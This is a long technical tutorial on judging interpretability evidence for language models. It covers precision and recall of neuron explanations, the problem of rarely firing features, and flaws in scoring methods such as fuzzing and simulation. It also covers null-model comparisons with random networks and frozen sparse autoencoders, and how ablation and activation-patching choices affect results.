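An explanation can go wrong by being too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for this work, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" covers every firing but also many cases in which the feature is silent. "The word 'stop' after 'don't'" is right whenever it applies but misses the firings after "won't". Researchers measure the two errors separately:

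- recall = the share of the neuron's firings that the description covers
- precision = the share of cases fitting the description in which the neuron does fire

This test uses the description to predict the neuron's activity. The earlier example with 10,000 tokens used the neuron's activity to predict dates, so it counted hits and false alarms the other way round.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured two kinds of error in OpenAI's best explanations, using a random 300 of the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. To find cases where an explanation wrongly predicted a firing, they had GPT-3.5 list twenty words or phrases that fitted it and put each one into a sentence. To find firings the explanation had missed, they searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge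 whether the explanation covered them. They checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

On average, the explanations had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. The neuron did not fire on about a third of the cases its explanation covered, and half of its firings fell outside the explanation. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low, was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored zero, so the real ones did contain information. But one neuron that supposedly fired on days of the week responded to "Wednesday" and not to "Thursday", and another, supposedly for reflexive pronouns, responded to "themselves" and not to "herself". The explanations in this group all had OpenAI scores between 0.8 and 1, and those with higher scores did no better on the new test (the correlation was −0.1), although such a narrow range leaves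 little room for a relationship to appear.

Huang and colleagues explain how OpenAI's scoring could miss such errors. It used ten excerpts for each neuron, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", half of the explanation is wrong, but the score can reflect this only if "2001" appears in one of the excerpts. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

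Huang and colleagues then tested whether the explanations identified neurons that the model uses. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" correctly. If certain neurons represent the year, giving them the activations they have when the year in the sentence is 2000 should make the model answer 2001. They ran such tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, choosing neurons by their explanations. On most tasks, these neurons had no more effect than the same number of random ones. Neurons explained as relating to numbers had more effect than random ones. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant tokens had a far larger effect still, so the model had neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the explanations were a poor way to find them. They found no single neuron that could change the answer alone on any task.

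This is strong evidence against using the explanations to decide which neurons to edit, but weaker evidence that they describe the neurons' inputs incorrectly. OpenAI had never claimed that the explanations described the neurons' effects, so the observational test is the fairer criticism of the original claim.

Some of the explanations were also too vague to test properly. More than 30% of those in OpenAI's full set contained the phrase "related to". Another explanation, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues suggested that a formal language might be better for writing explanations, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) has since introduced a structured language for describing features.

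### When the neuron rarely fires

Suppose a neuron fires on one token in 1,000. A description of it catches 95% of the firings and wrongly flags only 5% of the other tokens, which sounds excellent. In 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, the neuron fires on 100 and the description catches 95 of them. The neuron is silent on the other 99,900, and the description wrongly flags 4,995 of those. Its precision is therefore

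95 ÷ (95 + 4,995) = 0.019

The neuron fires on only about 2% of the flagged tokens. The description is informative, because a flagged token is still about 19 times as likely to be a firing as an average token, but it is far too broad to be an account of what the neuron responds to. To reach even 50% precision, it would have to flag about 0.1% of the tokens on which the neuron is silent, instead of 5%.

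A test that uses equal numbers of firing and silent tokens hides this problem. With 100 of each, the same description flags 95 firing tokens and 5 silent ones, so its precision is 95%. The correlation between flags and firings is also higher, at 0.90 in the balanced test compared with 0.13 in ordinary text, if we count each token as either firing or silent.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked which measures can detect a description that is too broad or too narrow. They begin with six pictures (two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires on pets. The measures they compare include intersection over union (IoU), which divides the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron by the number that do either or both.

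| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Checking whether a label fits a neuron's top examples measures only recall, the share of inputs activating the neuron that fit the label. A label that is too broad can still have high recall. If a neuron responds to pets, "animal" scores as well as "pet", and "text" would score perfectly for every neuron in a language model. Precision, the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the neuron, exposes these broad labels, but it doesn't reveal when a label is too narrow, such as "dog" for the pet neuron.

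Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests and applied them to 18 measures. They started with the correct labels for a neuron, then randomly removed half of them in one test and added wrong labels at random until there were twice as many in the other. A usable measure should give a lower score in both cases. Five measures passed, including ordinary correlation, F1 and IoU. Correlation failed when it was calculated on a mixture of top and random examples, the kind of sample OpenAI had used. It detected the extra labels for only 60% of neurons, compared with more than 99% when all the examples were chosen at random. Most of the failures occurred because neurons fired rarely. For idealised neurons that fired on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except recall could detect the extra labels.

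Errors by human raters cause the same problem. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that crowd workers were wrong about 13% of the time when judging whether a picture showed something as simple as a lizard. If three workers make independent errors and the majority decides, the result is still wrong about 4.6% of the time. This is close to the 5% in the example above, so if the concept is rare, most of the pictures labelled as showing it would be mislabelled.

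The researchers estimated how likely a picture was to show the concept before anyone rated it, then used Bayes' rule to update that probability with the workers' ratings. They also showed workers more of the pictures that most affected the correlation, and weighted the answers to correct for this selection. Together, these steps cut the estimated cost of the evaluation from $108,000 to $720, which makes it practical to test a description across the full range of activations instead of only the highest ones.

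### Newer scores

Many researchers have replaced simulation with simpler tests. In detection scoring, a language model reads the description and a set of texts and decides which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the description. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), EleutherAI's system, which uses detection and open models, costs about 1/150 as much as OpenAI's method. The lower cost makes it feasible to score very large SAEs, but it doesn't solve the problem of rare firing. Researchers often report these scores as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on firing examples and the accuracy on silent ones. Balanced accuracy was one of the measures that failed the test with extra labels.

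Another approach is to test the description on newly written text. *SAEExplainer* (2026) has a language model read the description and write five texts that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average. A second test artificially increases the feature's activation while the model writes, and asks a judge to distinguish the resulting text from two others produced with random features. A description could pass one test and fail the other. *FADE* (2025) reports four measures. One tests whether text written from the description activates the feature, two compare the feature's activations with how well existing texts fit the description, and the last checks whether increasing the feature's activation produces matching text.

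Tests that use only newly written text favour descriptions that are too narrow, because they don't detect firings that the description misses. If the date neuron were labelled "dates in December", the texts would mention 12 December and 25 December, the neuron would fire, and the label would pass. Oikarinen and colleagues make this criticism of generation-based scores in general.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how reliably a feature fires on texts similar to those known to activate it, regardless of how the feature is described. They gave a language model fifteen activating excerpts, without a description of the feature, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features in one SAE that looked almost perfect by the usual measure, with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired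 on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 (2%) that fired on a fifth or fewer.

The language model might have written poor imitations of the activating excerpts. To check this, Tian and colleagues showed human raters the activating excerpts along with one more text, which was either another genuine activating excerpt, a text written for an unrelated feature, or one of the new texts that had failed to activate the feature. The raters didn't know which kind they were seeing. They judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the activating excerpts, compared with 83% of the genuine ones, so the failures mostly came from the features rather than from poor imitations. Tian and colleagues had to exclude rare features and those that stopped firing when an excerpt was shortened, which removed 79% of features in SAEs of the largest size they tested.

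A score can also depend heavily on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same SAE features after changing the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the description, or the description's wording. For each change, they calculated the share of variation in scores that came from stable differences between features. When they only reworded the descriptions of features in a small Pythia model, this share was 0.86 for simulation scores and 0.82 for detection scores. When they drew new examples from the same collection, it fell to about zero for simulation and 0.18 for detection. The ten best features under one draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as two random sets of ten would. Average scores changed much less, so a comparison of averages can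 look stable even when the choice of individual features is close to random. Anyone relying on a particular neuron's score should repeat the scoring on several draws and report how much the results vary.

It is possible to score well on fuzzing without reading the description. Chen looked at fuzzing results for 500 SAE features on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions and scores. The activating excerpts were usually 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so the ninth token was almost always marked. It was almost never marked in the silent excerpts. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. Chen had to reconstruct the marks because the website had not stored them, but a rule that only counted the marks, and so did not depend on their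 reconstructed positions, still scored 0.969.

OpenAI's simulation data had a similar weakness. For each neuron, the five top excerpts came before the random ones. A rule that predicted activity throughout the first five excerpts and none in the rest had a correlation of 0.227 with the real activations across 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. Chen thought of this rule after seeing the data, so its score is somewhat inflated.

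In the few fuzzing examples where the position of the marks pointed to the wrong answer, the language models rarely followed it, so these results do not show that the models relied on position. But a high score is not evidence for a description if a rule that ignores the description could score as well. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule beside every score and repeating the test with the descriptions shuffled among the features. On excerpts that Chen cut at random positions, one commercial model scored 0.331 with the correct descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The first score is modest, but the difference shows that the model was using the descriptions.

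A description that predicts activations well may still name the wrong property if two properties usually occur together, like "doctor" and "male" in the translation example. Changing one property at a time can separate them. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They first used F1 to match SAE features to labels that people had given to pictures. Then they tested the matches on pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. When the belly changes from plain to striped, the feature for stripes should switch on and the one for plain bellies should switch off. Larger SAEs tended to match the labels better but respond less reliably to the changes, so choosing an SAE by F1 alone would have favoured the wrong ones.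 With text, the researcher could change "We met on 12 March" to "We met on Platform 12". If her neuron fires just as strongly on the 12, it may only be responding to numbers.

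## Comparing a finding with random networks and random features

Suppose the description "dates" predicts the neuron's activations on ordinary text with a correlation of 0.3. To interpret that number, the researcher needs to compare it with the result from a null model, which is a system known to lack the claimed mechanism, such as the same network with random weights. She runs her whole method on the null model, including the search that led her to the neuron. If the null model scores about as well, the 0.3 is no evidence that training produced a date neuron.

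### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. The standard analysis of the time reported places in its brain whose signals predicted the emotional scenes. The analysis tested many small volumes of the brain separately without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

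Méloux and colleagues (2025) retell this story in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* and produce a counterpart in a language model. They fed 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews to a BERT with random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence. In every layer, they found the main directions along which these averages varied and tested whether a sentence's position along each direction correlated with the review being positive or negative. Some correlations passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05. They deliberately didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and they don't expect these correlations to survive that correction.

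A simple probe could also predict the sentiment to some extent, and this is harder to dismiss as a fluke. Even a random BERT starts by giving each word its own vector, and the average of the vectors in a sentence keeps traces of which words were in it. From labelled examples, a probe can learn that the traces of "awful" go with bad reviews. The prediction is real, but the probe learned about sentiment from the labels, since the network had never been trained.

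### A p-value from random networks

To separate what training contributes from what any network would pass on, Méloux and colleagues repeat the analysis on B copies of the network, each with fresh random weights. They then calculate

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) ÷ (B + 1)

The two 1s count the trained network as one of the B + 1 networks. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its probability of coming first would be 1 ÷ (B + 1). Suppose a researcher runs 99 random networks and three of them match or beat the trained one. Then p = 4 ÷ 100 = 0.04. If none do, p = 0.01, the lowest value that 99 random networks can give. At least 20 random networks are needed to get p below 0.05, because 1 ÷ 21 is about 0.048.

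Méloux and colleagues compared a trained BERT with 100 random networks on each of three probing tasks. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m. They randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. After all the random layers, this fell to about 38%. Probes on the trained layers explained more than probes on the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was far too large to be chance.

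BERT's other layers may still contain information about grammar. "Quickly" is nearly always an adverb, so a network that only passes on the identity of each word gives a probe much of what it needs. The comparison with random networks measures only what training adds. The sentiment result also leaves open the possibility that training added something. The advantage over the random networks grew towards the later layers, and a larger sample of sentences might have made it significant.

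### Searching through thousands of neurons

The formula applies to a single test. Suppose the researcher screens 5,000 neurons for a response to dates and accepts any with p below 0.05. If none of them actually responds to dates, about 5,000 × 0.05 = 250 will still pass.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 ÷ 5,000 = 0.00001. With B random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1 ÷ (B + 1), so she would need about 100,000 of them to reach that threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false finds among the neurons she reports rather than the chance of even one. But with 99 random networks the lowest possible p-value is 0.01, and under this correction she could report neurons at that value only if at least 1,000 of the 5,000 reached it.

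She can account for the search with less computation by searching all 5,000 neurons in each of 99 random networks and recording only the best score from each. If the best neuron in the trained network beats all 99 scores, p = 0.01 for the search as a whole. Choosing the neuron on one set of texts and scoring it on another is still a good idea, but it doesn't replace searching the random networks, because one of their thousands of neurons may happen to give a large weight to the vectors for month names, and it will respond to dates in any text.

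She may also have searched more widely than she remembers. If she would have been just as pleased to find a football neuron or a chemistry neuron, the search through each random network should include those labels too.

### Saliency maps and control tasks

Null models have a longer history in two other parts of interpretability. One is the study of saliency maps, which highlight the pixels on which an image classifier supposedly based its answer. People often judged these maps by eye, and found a map convincing if it outlined the bird in a photograph of a bird.

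In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the resulting saliency maps with the originals. Plain gradient maps, which show how much a small change in each pixel would alter the classifier's score, changed as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, did not change even when every layer was random. With two other methods, the bird in the input image was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the map's positive and negative values no longer matched those in the original.

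A second test trained classifiers on shuffled labels, so that they could only memorise their training pictures. Guided backpropagation still produced plausible-looking maps for these classifiers. Some saliency maps outlined the bird because its outline was in the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues also found that these maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained network.

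However, whether a method passes can depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the right label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in these images, and it passed because its maps looked different from those of a random network. In a photograph of a single bird, a sound method and an edge detector would both highlight the bird, which makes them hard to tell apart.

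For probes, the worry is that a powerful enough classifier can learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, an early language model. Their real task was to tag each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. "March" might always be a preposition and "table" always an adverb. No linguistic knowledge helps with that, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the tag of each word. They then defined

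selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also memorise nearly all the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be slightly higher on the first layer because each word's identity is easier to read there.

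Seven years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents selectivity as a way to judge probes. But selectivity has a weakness because the random tags depend only on the word, and a language model's activations contain the word's identity, so success on the control task doesn't come from the probe alone. This problem arose in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) with a method that uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.5% on the control task, less than 20 points below its score on the real one. By selectivity, it would have been the worst probe in the study, but the study's other tests had pointed to the opposite conclusion.

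### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers often cite high description scores, such as those from fuzzing, as evidence that an SAE is good. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) calculated the same scores for SAEs trained on networks with wholly or partly random weights. They made several versions of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In some, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same average size and spread as the original weights. In others, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest. They also used the models as they were before training.

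The fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but in the smallest, the random versions scored noticeably lower. A further control kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared. Scores then fell to near chance. The fuzzing test can therefore detect when there is no consistent structure to describe, but in a large model, a high score can reflect structure that didn't come from training.

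One reply is that a random transformer still carries structure from its input. Heap and colleagues take this seriously and show why it could happen. Suppose that a token's vector x is a sum of a few active features z, each with its own direction in a matrix D, plus some noise: x = Dz + noise. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

Every feature now has a new direction, but the same few features are active as before, and an SAE may find them just as easily. In toy experiments, random networks with non-linear steps, which real layers also contain, kept this sparse structure and sometimes seemed to strengthen it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in the full-size models.

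If this is right, the SAE on a random transformer has correctly found a direction that stands for "March". That direction exists because the input contained the word, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned a concept.

The kinds of feature in the two networks do differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If p(t) is the share of its total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

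H = −Σ p(t) × log₂ p(t)

A feature that fires only on "March" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on the names of all twelve months has an entropy of log₂ 12, or about 3.6. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features there depended less on particular words. In random models, it tended to stay low because most features fired on only one or a few tokens. Entropy measures abstraction only indirectly, since a feature that fires on unrelated words also scores high, but it showed a difference between trained and random models that the description scores did not.

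The similarity between trained and random networks may also be specific to text. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on transformers that play board games, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest language is unusual because its rare items, such as uncommon words, are already meaningful concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

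Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which contains the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. The study compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- Frozen decoder: the directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns.
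- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.
- Frozen encoder: the pattern to which each feature responds stays random, and the SAE learns only the firing threshold and the directions.

They tested these on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with 73,728 features per SAE. They measured interpretability with detection scoring on 200 random features, using 100 texts for each. The best frozen baseline scored 0.87 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

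The table gives their other main measures for one type of SAE. "Variance explained" is 1 if the SAE reconstructs the activations perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting their average. "Probing" is how accurately the single best feature identifies a concept, such as the language of a text. "Editing" measures whether changing features can alter one fact without altering others, for example changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language as French.

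| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. Their headline figures use the best baseline on each measure, which scored 0.69 on probing, against 0.72 for the trained SAE, and 0.73 on editing, against 0.72. But no single baseline did that well on everything. They also made 30 comparisons per measure, across three layers in two models, with three training runs for each SAE. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on variance explained, in 21 on probing and in 20 on editing. With only three runs each, the remaining comparisons don't establish that the baseline and the trained SAE were equal.

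The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Its cosine similarity limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was at right angles to its starting position. Two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has practically no chance of lying within reach of any of the 73,728 starting directions. That rules out a close match, but a partial match could still be useful. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, variance explained fell to 0.69 and editing to 0.68, while probing fell only to 0.64.

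Even so, the results make a high score much less impressive on its own. An interpretability score of 0.90 is only slightly higher than the 0.87 of a largely random SAE, and a probing score has to be compared with the 0.69 that random directions can reach when there are 73,728 to choose from. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs in general, and recommend training all three baselines alongside any new kind of SAE.

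They also tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. The activations had 100 dimensions and were generated from 3,200 features, of which about 20 were active at a time. Each SAE had exactly 3,200 entries. In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but one type, TopK, recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%.

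Uneven feature frequencies may partly explain the gap. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, so an SAE can reconstruct a lot while missing nearly all the rare ones. This doesn't explain the results of the simpler version, in which all features were equally common. There, three types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. TopK's success didn't carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions again performed nearly as well as the trained one. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike those in real text.

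### Which null to use

Random networks and random SAEs lack different things, so beating one supports a different claim from beating the other. A trained SAE that beats a frozen one shows that training the SAE helped, but says nothing about whether the language model learned the features or received them with its input. For the date neuron, these are some of the options:

| Null model | What it keeps | What a better score supports |
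|---|---|---|
| Shuffled date labels | The network and its activations | The neuron's activation is related to dates |
| Random weights throughout | The texts and the architecture | Training strengthened that relation |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The trained vector for each token | The layers add to what the embeddings contain |
| Randomly rotated activations | All the information in the layer | This neuron tracks dates better than random directions do |

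A researcher who claims only that the neuron fires on dates needs just the shuffled labels. This test takes little compute because she can record the activations once and reuse them for every shuffle, which makes 100,000 repetitions practical. If she claims that the model learned to detect dates, she also needs random weights. The rotated activations matter if she thinks the single neuron is special. In the BERT study, the top sentences for random directions showed patterns as often as those for neurons.

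*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls to check whether its probes detect more than an activation's position. The probes read an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning and predict whether patching it in will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The first control gives every activation at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. The second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, to test whether the probe can distinguish successes from failures there. All 50 of the main probes beat this second control, so they had picked up more than position. Their average advantage was 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect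 ranking scores 1.

### Measures that tell trained SAEs from untrained ones

A measure that scores random SAEs highly can be replaced. Klotz and colleagues, whose paired bird pictures differed in one property at a time, tested their own measures and three older ones on image models. They compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations.

Their F1 match between features and picture labels fell clearly for both nulls. Their other measure turns the test on paired pictures into a score. For each pair, they record whether the features matched to the added property switch on (+1), switch off (−1) or stay the same (0), and do likewise for the property that was removed. The score is

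average change for the added property − average change for the removed property

If the features for stripes switch on in 40 of 100 pairs and those for plain bellies switch off in 30, with no other changes, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. The score dropped almost to zero for the untrained SAE and the random activations.

The older measures were worse at distinguishing trained SAEs from untrained ones. One, which scores features higher when they fire on similar images, hardly changed between the two. Another separated them on photographs of everyday scenes but not on photographs of birds. A third, based on whether nearby images stay close together, gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones.

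Even the F1 match needs a baseline, because a longer list of features offers more chances of a lucky match. Untrained SAEs scored higher as they grew, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Their method also needs pictures with reliable labels for each property, and nobody has such labels for most of what a language model might represent.

### After the nulls have failed

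*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* describes one test that null controls show to be useless for its purpose, and another that rejects every null but still leaves the claim in doubt. The first uses CKA, a common measure of how similar two networks' activations are. CKA is calculated from the two sets of activations alone, so a high CKA can't support a particular mapping from one network's activations to the other's, though researchers might cite it for that. When the study scrambled a mapping with a random rotation, the mapping's predictions became worse than always guessing the average, but CKA stayed exactly the same. A test that accepted mappings with either a high CKA or accurate predictions accepted 12 of 20 null mappings between Pythia models. A test of whether a change in one network had the corresponding effect in the other rejected all 20.

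The test for SAE features looked much better. It labels a feature with the next token that is most over-represented when the feature fires, and accepts the label if that token is more than four times as common there as in the text overall. If "March" is the next token 0.1% of the time overall and 2% of the time when the feature fires, the label passes because the token is 20 times as common. The test rejected all 16 nulls in the study, one of each kind in each of four SAEs: a random direction, a feature with its coordinates scrambled, a noisy copy of a real feature and a feature that almost never fired.

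The study then tested whether accepted features affect the model in the way their labels suggest. It took the 150 most strongly enriched features from each SAE and removed each feature's contribution from the residual stream, using texts that had not been used to choose the labels. A feature passed if removing it made predictions of the labelled token worse, and significantly more so than predictions elsewhere. The study compared each feature with up to three controls from the same layer that had similar firing rates and strengths but different labels. After dropping features whose token was too rare in the new texts or which had no suitable control, 405 remained.

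Ablation supported the labels of 45% of these features and 0.5% of the controls. The difference has a 95% confidence interval of 29 to 58 percentage points, so a strongly enriched label does carry information about what a feature does, well beyond the effect of removing any equally active feature. But rejecting all 16 nulls does not prove that the accepted labels describe the features' effects, since ablation failed to support more than half of them. The nulls were also fairly easy to reject, because even the noisy copies had lost most of the originals' enrichment. Even when a feature beats every null, a rival explanation for it can beat them too.

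The 45% also doesn't measure how many labels were correct, because the study's positive controls often failed in the larger Pythia model. In the two SAEs from the smaller model, where the controls worked, the test detected 90% of the controls and supported 40% of the enriched features. The result also depended on the kind of intervention. When features were switched on where they were normally inactive, instead of being removed, 65% passed, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests.

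## Intervening on a component and reading the effect

The two tests of feature labels in Pythia showed that the result of an intervention depends on both the component and how the researcher intervenes.

Intervening is still useful because recordings alone cannot show whether a component causes an output or only correlates with it. If attention heads pass the word "July" both to the date neuron and to a later MLP block, and only the MLP block uses it to change the number logits, the neuron's activation will predict those logits without contributing to them. Setting the activation by hand makes it independent of the heads, and the logits should then stay the same.

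### What to put in the component's place

Ablation needs a replacement value. If the date neuron's activation is about 2 on ordinary text and 8 on dates, setting it to zero removes the date signal, but also removes the 2 that later layers receive on nearly every token, so some of the damage may be unrelated to dates. Setting it to its average keeps the usual level, but an average can be a value that the component never takes, particularly for a head or layer whose output is a long list of numbers. Resampling avoids this by copying the component's output from a run on another, randomly chosen text. This adds noise, because each text supplies a different value. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used 15 alternative prompts for this reason.

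Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compared the three replacements on an attention head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. On the 2% of tokens where the head did most to raise the logit of the correct answer, ablating it shortened the residual stream in 91% of cases with resampling, 99% with the average and 100% with zero. The final rescaling step divides the stream by a number proportional to its length, so shortening the stream enlarges everything the other components have written. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been pushing it up. Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation because it alters the stream's length the most.

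### Which input to corrupt, and how

Activation patching usually takes three runs. With GPT-2 XL, a researcher might record the activations on "The Eiffel Tower is in", then run a corrupted prompt that no longer leads to "Paris". The third run repeats the corrupted prompt with one component's activation restored from the first run. If the model answers "Paris" again, that component carried something the answer depends on.

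Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how much the result depends on the corruption in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. One common method adds random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower", with a spread three times that of the model's token vectors. Another swaps in a similar name, such as "The Colosseum". Earlier work with noise had located factual recall in the middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of prompts, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. They saw a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but it was hardly visible with swapped names. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped names.

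Noise does not always exaggerate, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model the swap gave the sharper result. But noise can disrupt parts of the model that the researcher did not mean to change. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in GPT-2 small, on sentences like "Mary and John sat down, and John passed the salt to", which the model usually completes with the unrepeated name, "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced this behaviour to a circuit that includes "name mover" heads, which attend to the right name and copy it to the end. On intact sentences, these heads gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. After noise was added to the second "John", they split it between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers recovered the full preference for the right name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

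For these reasons Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping where possible. The swapped prompt must have as many tokens as the original so that the token positions line up. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from damaged prompts, therefore patched only prompts with replaced or misspelt words and left out those with words dropped or added.

The result also depends on which word is corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", they missed most of the three name movers. When they instead corrupted the two names in the first clause, almost every variant of the method found all three. Corrupting the repeated name traces how the model works out which name to pick, while corrupting the first two traces where it handles the names themselves.

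Patching can also go from the corrupted run into the intact one, and the two directions can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to supply the answer, restoring one in the corrupted run brings the answer back, so both look important. But breaking one in the intact run changes nothing, so neither looks important. If the model needs both heads, restoring one doesn't bring the answer back, but breaking one removes it.

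### What to measure at the output

Probability is the easiest output to understand, but it cannot fall below zero. GPT-2 small has two heads that make the right name less likely in these sentences. After a swap, the model gave the right name a probability of only 0.03 on average, so no head could lower it by more than that on average. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a fall of at least 0.027. One of the two heads lowered the probability by only 0.022, so it went undetected.

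The difference between two logits has no such floor. Zhang and Nanda scale it as

effect = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (intact − corrupted)

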